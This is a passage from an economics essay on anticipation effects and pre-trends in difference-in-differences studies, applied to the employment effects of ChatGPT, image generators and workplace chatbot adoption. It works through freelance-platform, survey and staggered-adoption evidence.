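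But a dip in earnings before a training programme can also be an effect of the programme. Someone with a place on a course that starts next month may turn down a job. The usual remedy for Ashenfelter's dip, comparing later earnings with earnings from before the dip, leaves that lost month of pay out of the programme's costs. Malani and Reif give an example in which the early effect has the opposite sign to the later one. A law that banned development wherever endangered species lived protected those species once it was in force, but some American landowners had killed the animals on their land because they expected the ban.

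### The no-anticipation assumption

In *The Nonparametric Identification of Treatment Effects in Duration Models*, Abbring and van den Berg (2003) set out a formal condition, no anticipation, that rules out such behaviour. They study how long something lasts, such as a spell of unemployment, when a treatment such as a training course can start partway through. In that example, the condition means that the date of a future course does not change a person's chance of finding work before that date. They also show that, for any observed data, there is a model without anticipation that fits them, so evidence of anticipation has to come from other sources.

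The usual formula for the assumption has an odd feature. Read literally, it says that a release in November has no effect on employment in June, which is true of any release because causes come before their effects. Piccininni, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Stensrud (2025), in *Refining the Notion of No Anticipation in Difference-in-Differences Studies*, argue that researchers are really worried about the effect of the plan, or of people knowing about it. They write the assumption in terms of the plan instead:

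E[ Y_before(plan) | planned ] = E[ Y_before(no plan) | planned ]

Among those whose treatment was planned, average outcomes before it started must be the same as they would have been with no plan. This version of the assumption can fail, and it separates what happened because employers expected an AI product from what happened because the product came out.

### Two explanations of the same six quarters

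Two quite different histories produce exactly the numbers in the invented example, where the employment gap widened by 2 points every quarter.

| Quarter | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 (release) | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed gap | 0 | −2 | −4 | −6 | −8 | −10 |
| Early cuts: effect of AI | 0 | −2 | −4 | −6 | −8 | −10 |
| Early cuts: outside trend | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Outside trend only: effect of AI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
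| Outside trend only: outside trend | 0 | −2 | −4 | −6 | −8 | −10 |

If employers cut jobs early, AI had reduced exposed workers' employment by 10 points by the last quarter, and the losses began two quarters before the release. If an outside trend caused the whole decline, AI had no effect. Any mixture of the two fits the data equally well. More workers or more precise records would not help distinguish these explanations, because the example has no noise.

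The usual event study's estimate of −6 for the last quarter is wrong in both cases. If employers cut early, the loss in that quarter is 10 points, and the estimate omits the 4 points already lost by the baseline quarter. The event study also leaves out the jobs missing before the release. In that case, the gaps over all the quarters add up to 2 + 4 + 6 + 8 + 10 = 30 points, while the event study's estimates after the release add up to only 12.

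A researcher who notices the sloping leads and subtracts a straight line makes this worse. The adjusted effect is then exactly zero, which is correct if an outside trend caused the slope but misses a 10-point loss if employers cut jobs early because they expected the release.

Flat pre-trends don't rule out anticipation. Malani and Reif describe two states where doctors consider a new law equally likely, but only one state passes it. Doctors in both states respond beforehand, so the two states follow the same trend until the law passes. Similarly, if employers expecting AI cut hiring by the same percentage in exposed and less exposed jobs, the relative gap in hiring would not change.

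The estimate of −6 could still correctly measure the effect of the release itself, given that employers had already cut jobs early. That depends on what would have happened if the developer had cancelled the product at the end of the third quarter. If exposed employment would have stayed 4 points down, the release lowered it by a further 6 points by the last quarter. If employers would have hired those workers back, the whole 10-point fall depended on the release going ahead.

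### Moving the baseline back

When employers act early, the obvious correction is to measure from a quarter before they began. Callaway and Sant'Anna (2018), in *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods*, formalise this as limited anticipation. The researcher assumes that nobody responds more than δ periods before the treatment. If the treatment starts in period g, the last clean period is g − δ − 1, and with two groups the effect in period t is

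effect = gap in period t − gap in period (g − δ − 1)

In the example g is 4. The estimate for the last quarter then depends on δ as follows:

| Assumed window δ | Baseline quarter | Estimate | Error if employers cut early | Error if there was only an outside trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | −6 | 4 too small | 6 too large |
| 1 | 2 | −8 | 2 too small | 8 too large |
| 2 | 1 | −10 | none | 10 too large |

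If employers cut jobs early, allowing for each extra quarter of anticipation brings the estimate closer to the truth. Otherwise it moves the estimate further away, because, as Callaway and Sant'Anna point out, a longer window requires parallel trends to hold over a longer period. With δ at 2, the example also has no earlier quarter left for checking whether the trends were parallel.

*Difference-in-Differences for Policy Evaluation* (2022) describes "backing up" the analysis in this way as relatively straightforward. The arithmetic is simple, but Callaway and Sant'Anna's assumption is hard to apply because it requires a known δ. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025), a study of open-source software projects that began using the AI code editor Cursor, allows for one period of anticipation. That seems reasonable for a project whose members might try a tool shortly before they adopt it, but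 employers deciding how many graduates to recruit could be looking one quarter or three years ahead.

A longer history helps somewhat. If the researcher found data for four earlier quarters and the gap was 0 in all of them, that would rule out a constant trend of 2 points a quarter. An outside shock that began in the second quarter would still fit the data as well as early cuts would.

### Doctors and the cap on damages

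Malani and Reif tried to show that a real pre-trend was due to anticipation. Between 1984 and 1998, several US states capped punitive damages, which courts award to punish outrageous conduct. A cap reduces what a doctor could lose in a malpractice case. The number of doctors in high-risk specialties rose in these states, relative to other states, well before the caps passed. Most researchers would have concluded that something other than the caps was attracting doctors.

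To allow for anticipation, Malani and Reif used two models. One adds separate effects for a fixed number of years before the law, from one to four. The other assumes that people give each future year less weight than the one before it:

outcome this year = β × (law this year + θ × law expected next year + θ² × law expected in two years + …)

Here θ is between 0 and 1. A permanent law that everyone foresees has an effect of β / (1 − θ) once it is in force, and θ times that in the year before. For instance, if β is 1 percent and θ is one half, the effect is 2 percent once the law is in force, 1 percent a year earlier and 0.5 percent a year before that. With this model, the researcher does not have to choose a window, but the model imposes a particular shape on the early response.

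| Preferred estimates | Each of the two years before the cap | After the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring anticipation | assumed to be 0 | 1.1% |
| Allowing for anticipation | 0.9 to 1.9% | 1.5 to 2.6% |

Allowing for anticipation therefore made the estimated effect up to twice as large. But the early effects were not statistically significant in the model with a fixed number of years, or in the discounting model when Malani and Reif used past numbers of doctors as a proxy for expectations.

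Even here, how to treat outside trends mattered much more than whether doctors had acted early. Without a separate straight-line trend for each state, the fixed-window estimates of the effect after the cap were 7.1 to 8.9 percent.

Most of the evidence for anticipation comes from sources other than the number of doctors. Doctors had a reason to act early because moving a practice is expensive and lawsuits can concern past work. They could also have known that a cap was coming. Pennsylvania passed its cap in January 1997, and in the previous four years its two largest newspapers ran 84 articles mentioning "tort reform". One article, published about two years before the law, described a cap on punitive damages as a key goal of the state administration.

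Malani and Reif also looked for other causes of the rise in doctor numbers before punitive damage caps passed. Doctors' lobbies had concentrated on different reforms, and most of the caps applied to every industry. If lawmakers had been reacting to a shortage of doctors, numbers should have been falling beforehand, but they were rising. If business-friendly states were attracting more doctors anyway, the rise should have continued after the caps passed, but it did not.

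This is a reasonable case, but Malani and Reif say they have no test that sharply separates anticipation from an outside cause. A later study of a related reform, *Damage Caps and the Labor Supply of Physicians* (2016), also gives some reason for doubt. It found no evidence that the total number of doctors treating patients rose in nine states that capped damages for pain and suffering and other non-economic harm between 2002 and 2005. If caps do not attract doctors, doctors have nothing to anticipate, although the two kinds of cap may work differently.

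### Evidence that could separate the explanations

The most useful evidence of anticipation is dated news about the release. Employers cannot respond to a product before they have some reason to expect it, so cuts that begin just after an announcement suggest anticipation, while cuts that begin well before it suggest another cause. Piccininni and colleagues cite a study by Peng in which Pennsylvania health insurers changed their premiums before the federal government had approved the state's Medicaid expansion. The insurers could act on the state's application, which had been filed before the premiums were due.

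If employers make cuts before a release because they have inside knowledge of the model, companies with preview access should reduce hiring before similar companies without it. The firms compared have to be in the same line of business, because AI developers tend to choose technology companies as partners, and those companies were also more exposed to the technology slump of 2022.

Delays offer another test. If a developer postpones an expected model, employers who were cutting jobs in anticipation have a reason to resume hiring, while an outside trend should continue as before. A short delay would reveal little, because a firm planning five years ahead is unlikely to change its plans over three months. Some cuts, such as closing a graduate training scheme, are also slow to reverse.

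Data from long after the release are less informative for AI than for the damage caps. Early cuts should level off once employers have adjusted, as the number of doctors did. But AI models keep improving, so a real AI effect could keep growing for years and look like a trend.

### A variable that follows the outside cause

Freyaldenhoven, Hansen and Shapiro (2019), in *Pre-Event Trends in the Panel Event-Study Design*, estimate the outside cause from a second variable, which must respond to that cause but not to the event. For a study of AI and office jobs, the variable might be employment of cleaners and security guards in the industries that employ the most exposed workers, compared with cleaners and guards elsewhere. A slump in those industries would reduce employment of their cleaners and guards, whose work a language model can't do.

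The method rescales the second variable so that its movement before the event matches the outcome's, then subtracts it from the outcome. In the example, the exposed workers' leads are +4 and +2. Suppose the cleaners' leads are +2 and +1, so the slump affects exposed workers twice as much as cleaners. If the cleaners' lags are −1, −2 and −3, doubling them gives −2, −4 and −6, which matches the exposed workers' decline, so the slump explains all of it. If cleaners' employment instead stops falling at the release, the method attributes the full −2, −4 and −6 to AI.

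This is less demanding than using the cleaners as an ordinary control variable, which removes the bias only if they measure the slump perfectly. It is also safer than extending a straight line, because the slump can speed up or stop after the release.

Freyaldenhoven and colleagues applied the method to SNAP, the American food assistance programme. Households often join after their income falls, and lower income also changes what people buy. Without adjustment, joining SNAP appears to reduce the share of cheaper store-brand goods in a household's food spending by 0.4 percentage points. When they use income to account for the outside cause, the reduction is 0.7 points.

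The method did not work in their minimum wage example. They used employment of adults aged 25 to 55 to track the strength of the labour market, because minimum wages probably have little effect on that group. But adult employment had no clear trend before minimum wage increases, so there was almost nothing to rescale. The confidence interval for the effect on teenagers' employment ran from minus infinity to plus infinity.

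Because of that failure, the method would give no answer if employers cut early and there was no slump, since cleaners' employment would be flat before the release. Flat employment would be some evidence against a slump, but it could also mean that cleaners were a poor guide to whatever was hurting office workers. Freyaldenhoven and colleagues extend the method to allow for early effects, but like Callaway and Sant'Anna, they have to assume that the researcher knows how early those effects begin.

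### Whether employers could have foreseen ChatGPT

Anticipation of ChatGPT could explain the fall in job adverts that began in spring 2022 only if employers acted about seven months before the release, on very little information. OpenAI published ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview" without announcing a date beforehand, and there was no equivalent of Pennsylvania's 84 newspaper articles.

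Callaway and Sant'Anna think the no-anticipation assumption is likely to hold when people do not know in advance when a treatment will come, or do not choose it. Employers did not know ChatGPT's release date in advance or choose it, so it meets both conditions.

A well-informed company could still have expected something similar. OpenAI had introduced GPT-3, an earlier language model, in 2020 and dropped the waiting list for developers in November 2021. Anyone who used GPT-3 could see that the next version might write competent emails or summaries. But the fall in job adverts covered a fifth of all occupations, so a few far-sighted companies could not have caused much of it. Even at the end of 2023, few large firms told the Census Bureau that they planned to use AI, so it seems unlikely that many were cutting jobs because of it in spring 2022.

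Use of GPT-3 may have reduced employment, mainly in jobs such as writing marketing copy, where start-ups were already selling tools built on it. GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types, is the more obvious possible cause of job losses in software. GitHub opened a limited preview of it in June 2021 and began selling it to individual programmers in June 2022.

These dates do not fit the early decline very well. Adverts for the most exposed jobs peaked about nine months after the Copilot preview began and were already falling when Copilot went on general sale. Copilot also gave firms no reason to advertise fewer jobs for accountants or customer service staff. Earlier tools could explain a small part of the fall in adverts for programmers and copywriters, but to measure that part, a researcher would have to use those tools' own release dates.

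Anticipation is a more serious possibility for the later part of the record. In the payroll study's comparison of jobs within the same firm, the decline became significant only in 2024. That could be a delayed effect of ChatGPT, an effect of better models released in 2023, or a response to models employers expected in 2025 and 2026. The first two would be lags and the third a lead, but all three would produce the same fall in 2024.

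### Releases that people expect

After ChatGPT, employers knew that better models were coming. Suppose a release will eventually reduce exposed employment by 10 points, and employers consider the release 80 percent likely and cut jobs in proportion to that probability. They make 8 points of cuts before the release and only 2 after it. An event study with the usual baseline would then attribute only 2 of the 10 points to the release.

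Moving the baseline back is also harder for later releases. The baseline has to come before employers began to expect the product, but at that point they may still have been adjusting to the previous one. GPT-4 came out less than four months after ChatGPT. A baseline six months before GPT-4 would fall before ChatGPT, and the estimate would include the effects of both.

### What executives and workers expect

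Surveys can measure employers' expectations directly. Around the end of 2025, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues surveyed 734 American executives, most of them chief financial officers, for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (2026). They asked how much using AI had changed employment at each company in 2025 and how much the executives expected it to change employment in 2026.

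| Average change in employment due to AI | 2025, realised | 2026, expected |
|---|---|---|
| Firms with 500 or more employees | −0.01% | −0.70% |
| Smaller firms | −0.01% | +0.08% |

Large firms had seen almost no effect but expected one soon, so they had a reason to hire cautiously before AI had replaced anyone. After weighting the answers to represent the whole economy, Baslandze and colleagues estimate that executives expected AI to remove about 502,000 jobs in 2026 (95 percent confidence interval: 262,000 to 741,000), or less than 0.4 percent of employment. More than half of the expected losses were in high-skill services and another fifth in finance.

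These averages are approximate because executives chose from bands such as "1 to 5%" rather than giving exact figures. Baslandze and colleagues found that respondents' past forecasts of their own sales, prices and wages were fairly accurate, but this does not show that they can predict the effects of a new technology. Baslandze and colleagues also report that a large international survey by Yotzov and colleagues had broadly similar results, with small past effects on employment and moderate expected effects.

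The survey is weaker evidence on whether firms had already acted on these expectations, because the question was about changes due to using AI. An executive who left a post empty in 2025 because a model might do the work in 2027 could truthfully have answered that using AI had changed nothing. Researchers would need to ask separately how many people a firm had decided not to hire because of what it expected AI to do, and when it decided this.

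Workers expect far more disruption than executives do. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, found that the average American worker sees a 20 percent chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years, rising to 25 percent among those who use it at work. The difference from the executives' figure is very large, though the two are not directly comparable because the executives' figure is a net change, which new jobs can offset.

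Such fears could change employment before any employer acts. Hartley and colleagues cite research showing that people who fear a layoff change how they look for work. If students avoid accounting because they expect AI to take it over, employment of young accountants falls even if firms want to hire as many as before.

In the same study, job adverts and separations in more exposed occupations showed no statistically significant response to the spread of generative AI. Early cuts should appear first in adverts, so this counts against large-scale anticipation. But as with any difference-in-differences estimate, the result would miss some of the effect if employers had already cut back before the comparison began.

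The clearest evidence that employers cut hiring because of what they expect AI to do comes from individual companies. In May 2023 IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told Bloomberg that the company would slow or pause hiring for back-office roles. He said he could easily see AI and automation replacing 30 percent of about 26,000 such jobs over five years.

Hartley and colleagues list seven companies, including Amazon, Microsoft and IBM, that have cited AI as a reason for major job cuts since 2025. Companies that cite AI seldom distinguish work it already does from work managers hope it will do, and they may prefer to blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. IBM's plan would also be hard to detect in an event study, because a pause based on what might happen over five years is not tied to the release of any one product.

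## Freelance markets around the launch of text and image generators

On online freelance platforms such as Upwork, clients post short remote jobs and freelancers around the world bid for them. Each post is a new decision to pay a person, and researchers can count the posts every day or week. A client who wants fewer product descriptions can stop buying them the same day, whereas a company that wants fewer junior accountants may take years to reduce their number, because it mostly waits for people to leave. Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* points out that ordinary employment contracts are rigid and bundle many tasks, so employment statistics may not reflect early use of AI.

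This speed leaves less time for other causes to affect the result. A trend as steep as the earlier slide in the payroll gap, about 0.45 points a month, would add less than 4 points over the eight months that a freelance study might cover, compared with 19 over the payroll study's 43 months. But freelance demand may drift faster than employment, and a short window does not rule out a shock that arrives in the same month as the release.

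### ChatGPT's first months

The main studies use data that end in 2023, so they describe only the early effects. *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024) followed about 79,000 freelancers on Upwork. *Who Is AI Replacing?* (Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, 2024) counted 1.2 million job posts on a large, unnamed platform. *Winners and losers of generative AI* (Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues, 2025) sorted more than 3 million posts from an unnamed platform into 116 groups by the skills they asked for.

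| | Hui and colleagues | Demirci and colleagues | Teutloff and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Jobs and earnings per freelancer, monthly | Job posts, weekly | Job posts, weekly |
| Exposed work | Writing, editing, proofreading | Writing, software and web development, engineering | 12 skill groups, mostly writing and translation |
| Comparison | Less affected occupations, without image work | Data entry, audio, video | 45 skill groups that language models could help little with |
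| Window | January 2022 to April 2023 | July 2021 to July 2023 | September 2021 to August 2023 |
| Relative change | Jobs −2%, earnings −5.2% | Posts −21% | Posts −24% |

The version that Demirci and colleagues published in *Management Science* in 2025 keeps the 21 percent figure. The averages behind this estimate show how much it depends on the comparison group. After ChatGPT's release, posts fell by 49 log points for writing, 36 for software and 24 for engineering. Posts in the comparison group also fell, by 24 log points for data entry and 7 each for audio and video, an average of about 13. Writing posts therefore fell by 49 − 13 = 36 log points relative to that group, or 30 percent.

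If data entry were the only comparison, the estimated fall would be 22 percent for writing, 11 percent for software and zero for engineering. If the comparison were only audio and video, the estimates would be 34, 25 and 16 percent. The analysis also covers only six kinds of work, three in each group, so its clustered standard errors are probably too small.

On the platform that Teutloff and colleagues studied, posts in the comparison group of unaffected skills rose by 16 log points. Posts for work that ChatGPT could replace fell by 28 log points relative to that group, so their actual number fell by 12 log points, or about 11 percent. (Teutloff and colleagues give 7 percent because they subtract percentages instead of log points.) More than half of the estimated gap therefore comes from growth in the comparison group.

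Hui and colleagues' estimate of a 2 percent fall in jobs looks much smaller than the other estimates, mainly because of how they transform the job counts. Most freelancers get no new job in a given month, and zero has no logarithm, so Hui and colleagues use the inverse hyperbolic sine, which behaves like a logarithm for large numbers and equals zero at zero. With so many zeros, the coefficients can't be read as percentage changes. If 18 of 100 freelancers get one job each in a month before the release and only 16 do in a month after it, jobs have fallen by 11 percent, but the average of the transformed numbers falls by 0.018, which looks like 1.8 percent. When Hui and colleagues use a Poisson regression, which is designed for counts, their data show a fall of about 14 percent.

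The earnings result is less certain. Without control variables, the estimated fall is 3.5 percent and not statistically significant. The controls include each freelancer's past income and number of past jobs, which ChatGPT could have changed in the months after its release.

The leads are fairly reassuring in all three studies. Teutloff and colleagues find a significant difference in only one week before the release, when posts for replaceable work briefly jumped. Hui and colleagues' monthly estimates show similar paths before the release and a growing decline after it. Demirci and colleagues report a p-value of 0.18 for a joint test of their leads, though such a test is unreliable with only six kinds of work. They also left out social media marketing, search engine optimisation and statistical analysis because the earlier trends in those fields were not parallel. Leaving them out makes the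 remaining leads look better, but the estimate barely changes, from −23 to −25 log points, with a wider comparison group that includes some of the omitted fields.

The studies agree about writing but not about programming. Demirci and colleagues find 21 percent fewer posts for software and web development, while Teutloff and colleagues find no significant change across the skills that ChatGPT complements, which include much of programming. *AI and Jobs* (2023) finds that web developers' work and earnings rose after ChatGPT's release, while translators' fell. It also estimates separate effects for the original ChatGPT and for GPT-4, and finds that some freelancers gained from the first and lost from the second. A comparison that treats November 2022 as the only event would average the two effects.

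### Two tools, two dates

Image generators reached the public some months before ChatGPT, and they threatened illustrators and designers rather than writers. If AI caused the losses, image work should have started to fall in mid-2022 and writing work only after ChatGPT's release that November. A general slump in freelance work would more likely have reduced both at once. The declines came in the predicted order, but without a clear break at each release date.

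Demirci and colleagues estimated the fall in job posts for graphic design and 3D modelling after 20 July 2022, relative to posts for data entry, audio and video. They made one estimate for the full year after that date and another for only the months between that date and ChatGPT's release.

| Method | Before ChatGPT | Whole year |
|---|---|---|
| Standard difference-in-differences | −13% | −17% |
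| Negative binomial, a model for counts | −8% | −12% |
| Callaway–Sant'Anna | −6%, not significant | −10%, significant only at the 10% level |
| Synthetic difference-in-differences, which reweights the comparison group | −11% | −16% |

Image work was probably already falling before ChatGPT was released. Writing and coding show no clear decline in those months, which serve as the pre-release period in the ChatGPT analysis. Hui and colleagues' data also show no clear decline in writing before the release. Together, the image and writing results are better evidence for an AI effect than either alone, because a rival cause would have to reduce work for designers in the summer and for writers in the winter.

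Hui and colleagues also find almost the same effects for the two tools. For freelancers who do image work, they estimate a 2.1 percent fall in jobs and a 5.2 percent fall in earnings. The similarity in the job effects depends on the inverse hyperbolic sine transformation. In the Poisson regressions, the number of jobs falls by 14 percent for writers and 5 percent for image workers, and the image estimate is too noisy to distinguish from zero.

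The image generators also have no single release date. OpenAI introduced DALL-E 2 in April 2022 but did not open it to everyone until September. Midjourney opened to the public in July, and Stable Diffusion followed in August. Hui and colleagues measure the effect from April, while Demirci and colleagues measure it from July and find no sign of an earlier decline (p = 0.73 for their leads). Both could be right, since the platforms may differ, but evidence that fits both an April and a July date is not enough to attribute the decline to one product.

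In the standard estimate, posts for 3D modelling also fell before ChatGPT's release, by 10 percent compared with 15 percent for graphic design. Image generators are an unlikely cause of the fall in 3D modelling, because most of these jobs require software such as AutoCAD and Solidworks, and the generators of 2022 produced flat pictures, not building plans or machine parts. If something other than AI caused that fall and affected graphic design equally, only a fall of about 6 percent in graphic design can be attributed to image generators. The Callaway–Sant'Anna method, however, gives no fall in 3D modelling and a 14 percent fall in graphic design.

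Image work also kept falling after ChatGPT came out. Two standard estimates by Demirci and colleagues imply that job posts were on average about 14 log points down before ChatGPT and 21 down afterwards. Demirci and colleagues attribute the difference to the gradual spread of image generators, but a winter slump across all creative work would produce the same pattern.

### Whether the losses lasted

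The newest evidence comes from staff at OpenAI and Upwork, which both have a commercial interest in the findings. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) compares what people do with ChatGPT with what clients request on Upwork. From the first half of 2023 to the first half of 2025, posts for content writing fell at more than twice the rate of posts overall. Their share of all posts then fell by almost a third in a year, to 1.3 percent in the first half of 2026. This decline has lasted too long to be a temporary dip after ChatGPT's release.

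Graphic design's share of posts barely fell in that last year and was still about 10 percent. If image generators permanently replaced many designers, most of the loss must have come earlier.

Of 63 categories of work, 43 fit a simple pattern of replacement, in which work that people used ChatGPT for relatively heavily lost share on Upwork and work they used it for relatively little gained share. Because the baseline is the first half of 2023, after ChatGPT's release, these figures show which work lost share but cannot be used to test whether the decline began with the release.

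### Where the clients' money went

A reader cannot tell from a fall in job posts alone whether clients bought AI instead. Stevens (2026) examines this in *Payrolls to Prompts* with spending data from firms that use Ramp, the expense management company where Stevens works. Freelance platforms' share of these firms' total spending fell from 0.66 percent in late 2021 to 0.14 percent in the third quarter of 2025, while the share that went to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85 percent. That is several times what the firms had ever spent on freelancers, so most of the AI spending must have paid for something other than replacing them.

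Stevens sorts firms by the share of their spending that went to freelance platforms in the second quarter of 2022 and runs an event study for each group. By the third quarter of 2025, the most exposed firms had cut that share by 15 percentage points and raised their AI share by 0.8 points, relative to the least exposed firms. To estimate substitution, Stevens divides the change in AI spending by the change in freelance spending:

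AI dollars per freelance dollar cut = rise in AI share / fall in freelance share

The estimate is $0.03 for the most exposed firms and $0.30 for a middle group, though the middle group's result is significant only in the last quarter. Stevens concludes that AI brings savings of 20 to 25 times, which does not quite match the $0.03 estimate, since three cents on the dollar would mean savings of about 33 times.

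A low ratio could also mean that AI replaced very little. Suppose a firm cuts $100 of freelance work, $90 because a project ended and $10 because a $3 AI subscription replaced the work. The ratio is $0.03, but Stevens's calculation assumes that AI explains the whole cut, when in this example it explains only a tenth.

The way Stevens chose the sample makes other causes of the decline likely. Every firm had to be paying freelancers in the first half of 2022, and the most exposed firms were those whose freelance share was high in one particular quarter. Many would have spent less later even without ChatGPT, because freelance projects end. Stevens also reports that the most exposed firms were already spending significantly more on freelancers in late 2021 than in the baseline period, so the decline may have begun before ChatGPT. Total spending on freelance platforms did not start to shrink until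 about the third quarter of 2024, almost two years after the release, even though clients could have switched in a day.

The study is still useful because it observes the same firms cutting freelance spending and raising AI spending. The evidence would be more convincing if it showed that firms cut freelance writing soon after they began paying for AI, while firms that started paying later were still buying freelance writing.

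### When freelancers and comparison groups move

Freelancers can change their line of work much faster than accountants can. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI*, find that ChatGPT helped freelancers move into programming, and that highly skilled freelancers moved most often. Programming jobs paid about $345 on average, compared with $239 for other work. According to Chin and colleagues, a study by Yiu and others found that freelancers exposed to AI also turned to new fields and bid for higher-value contracts.

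A writer who takes up programming does not directly change the number of job posts in either field, because clients write the posts, but the switch does change jobs and earnings per freelancer. Hui and colleagues collected freelancers' profiles in April 2023, so someone who had replaced "writer" with "web developer" by then would count as a web developer throughout. If the most adaptable writers switched, the writers who remained would make ChatGPT's effect on writers look worse than it was. But people who closed their accounts are missing from the data, which could hide some of the largest losses.

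ChatGPT can also change demand for the comparison work, and the estimate then mixes the two effects. In Teutloff and colleagues' data, posts for the comparison work rose. The release reduced posts for replaceable work by 24 percent if none of that rise was due to ChatGPT, but by only 11 percent if all of it was, for instance because clients who saved money on text spent it on video. Hui and colleagues think that ChatGPT reduced some of their comparison work too, which would make their estimates too small.

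Image generators can also bias the results of a study of ChatGPT. Teutloff and colleagues include graphic design in their comparison group of unaffected work because the first version of ChatGPT could not generate images, although other AI tools could. Their results hardly changed when they dropped graphic design from the group.

The end of the pandemic boom in online work is harder to rule out. The comparison cancels out any fall in demand that hit every kind of freelance work equally, but demand for writing may have depended more on businesses that moved online during lockdown. Demirci and colleagues' data start in July 2021, too late to show whether demand for writing was unusually high by then. When they ran their analysis as if ChatGPT had come out in November 2021, they found a relative fall of 7 log points. This fall was not statistically significant, but it was almost a third as large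 as the one they found after the real release.

### Lost gigs and lost jobs

The 21 percent fall measures job posts rather than employment. Demirci and colleagues found that clients awarded as few as a quarter of the jobs they posted. At that rate, a fall from 100 posts to 79 would mean about five fewer contracts, from 25 to 20. Teutloff and colleagues found that competition for the remaining work also increased, with about 22 percent more applicants per replaceable job, relative to unaffected work.

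Upwork is a sideline or an occasional source of work for most of its freelancers. The average freelancer in Hui and colleagues' sample started one job every two to three months and earned around $200 a month. Those who lost jobs on Upwork may have found other work that the data do not cover, although Hui and colleagues cite evidence that few freelancers use several platforms and that online hiring is a poor substitute for offline hiring. Only about 16 percent of the freelancers were in the United States, so most of the losses would not appear in American payroll records.

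The decline was also largest for short projects, the freelance work that least resembles a job. Teutloff and colleagues find that posts for replaceable work expected to last up to three weeks fell by 25 percent relative to unaffected work. For projects of 18 weeks or more, the fall was 6 percent and not statistically significant. An employer can drop a one-week writing contract as soon as a chatbot can write the text, but an employee who writes also answers emails, attends meetings and deals with customers.

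## Using each employer's own adoption date

ChatGPT became available to every employer on the same day, but employers started using AI at different times. A researcher who knows those adoption dates can compare a firm that started in mid-2023 with a similar firm that had not started yet. This comparison removes the effect of anything that affected both firms equally, such as rising interest rates or the end of the pandemic boom, even if it arrived in the same month as ChatGPT.

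Firms choose when to adopt AI, so parallel trends is harder to assume than with ChatGPT's release date, which they did not choose. A start-up that has just raised money may buy AI tools and hire staff in the same month, making it look as if AI created the jobs. A struggling company may adopt AI as part of a savings plan that also closes its graduate scheme, and AI may then be blamed for the lost jobs. The same problem arose with Ashenfelter's trainees, who signed up after a bad year.

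### How late adopters can distort the leads

Staggered adoption dates also cause a technical problem. The standard event-study regression estimates one coefficient for each quarter before or after adoption, shared by all firms. If AI affects early adopters differently from late ones, a shared coefficient fits neither group, and some of the error ends up in the leads, the coefficients for quarters before adoption. The economists Sun and Abraham pointed this out in 2021.

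Suppose three groups of firms are equal in size and have no earlier trends. AI reduces junior employment by 2 points at early adopters and by 12 points at late adopters.

| Change in junior employment since quarter 1 | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early adopters (start in quarter 2) | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Late adopters (start in quarter 3) | 0 | 0 | −12 |
| Never-adopters | 0 | 0 | 0 |

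The standard regression estimates a fall of 7 points in the adoption quarter, the average of 2 and 12. That is 5 points too small for the late adopters, and the regression partly compensates by setting their normal level 4 points too low. Their first quarter, when nothing had happened, then looks 4 points too high. The regression therefore estimates a lead of +4, the same as a real decline before adoption would produce.

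For three groups of equal size, the general rule is:

estimated lead = true lead + 0.4 × (early adopters' change on adoption − late adopters' change on adoption)

The same error can hide a real trend. Suppose junior employment at late adopters fell by 4 points between the first and second quarters, then stopped falling, while early adopters lost 10 points when they adopted. The estimated lead is 4 + 0.4 × (−10 − 0) = 0, so the study passes its pre-trend test.

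Callaway and Sant'Anna (2026), in *Pre-Testing in a DiD Setup using the did Package*, show that the standard regression can indicate a pre-trend where none exists. They simulate about 7,000 units with parallel trends throughout. The regression's leads were close to zero when every cohort had the same response to treatment, but were 0.94 and 0.42, both highly significant, when early cohorts responded more strongly.

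Newer estimators avoid this by treating each adoption cohort separately. For firms that adopt in quarter g, the effect by a later quarter t is

(their change from g − 1 to t) − (the same change at firms that had not adopted by t)

The researcher then averages these effects across cohorts. No firm that has already adopted serves as a comparison, so one cohort's response cannot affect another's leads. In the two examples, comparing late adopters with never-adopters gives the correct leads of 0 and +4. In the simulation, this method's joint test of the leads has a p-value of 0.79. But the method cannot correct for the reasons firms adopt when they do.

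### Danish workers who use chatbots

In late 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 highly exposed occupations including accountants, software developers and teachers. They linked the answers to monthly government records of pay, hours and occupation. They then compared people who used chatbots at work with people who did not, and workplaces that encouraged chatbot use (about 43 percent) with the rest.

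The survey did not record when people started using chatbots, so the study still uses ChatGPT's release as the event date. A workplace that began encouraging chatbots in autumn 2024 therefore counts as an adopter for the whole two years, which dilutes any effect. As a partial check, Humlum and Vestergaard looked separately at workers who already used chatbots in their 2023 survey, and again found no change in earnings.

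Chatbot users whose employers encouraged them earned about 9 percent more than comparable non-users, but they already earned more before ChatGPT came out, and their earnings were growing slightly faster. Once Humlum and Vestergaard subtract this trend, the effects on earnings and hours are close to zero, and the confidence intervals rule out average effects larger than 2 percent. Without subtracting it, they can rule out effects above 3 percent. Total hours at workplaces that encouraged chatbots also stayed the same to within 2 percent.

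Early-career employment fell in several of these occupations in Denmark, as in the American payroll records. But it fell no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbots. The estimates rule out a change of more than a third of a percentage point in the early-career share of jobs at those workplaces. Even a fall of that size at 43 percent of workplaces would lower the overall share by only 0.43 × 0.33 ≈ 0.14 points, less than a quarter of the actual fall of about 0.6 points.

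The 2 percent limit on hours is less strict than it sounds, because many people used chatbots without any encouragement.

| Employer's policy | Have used a chatbot at work | Use one daily |
|---|---|---|
| No initiative | 41% | 7% |
| Encouragement only | 76% | 18% |
| Encouragement, company chatbot and training | 93% | 28% |

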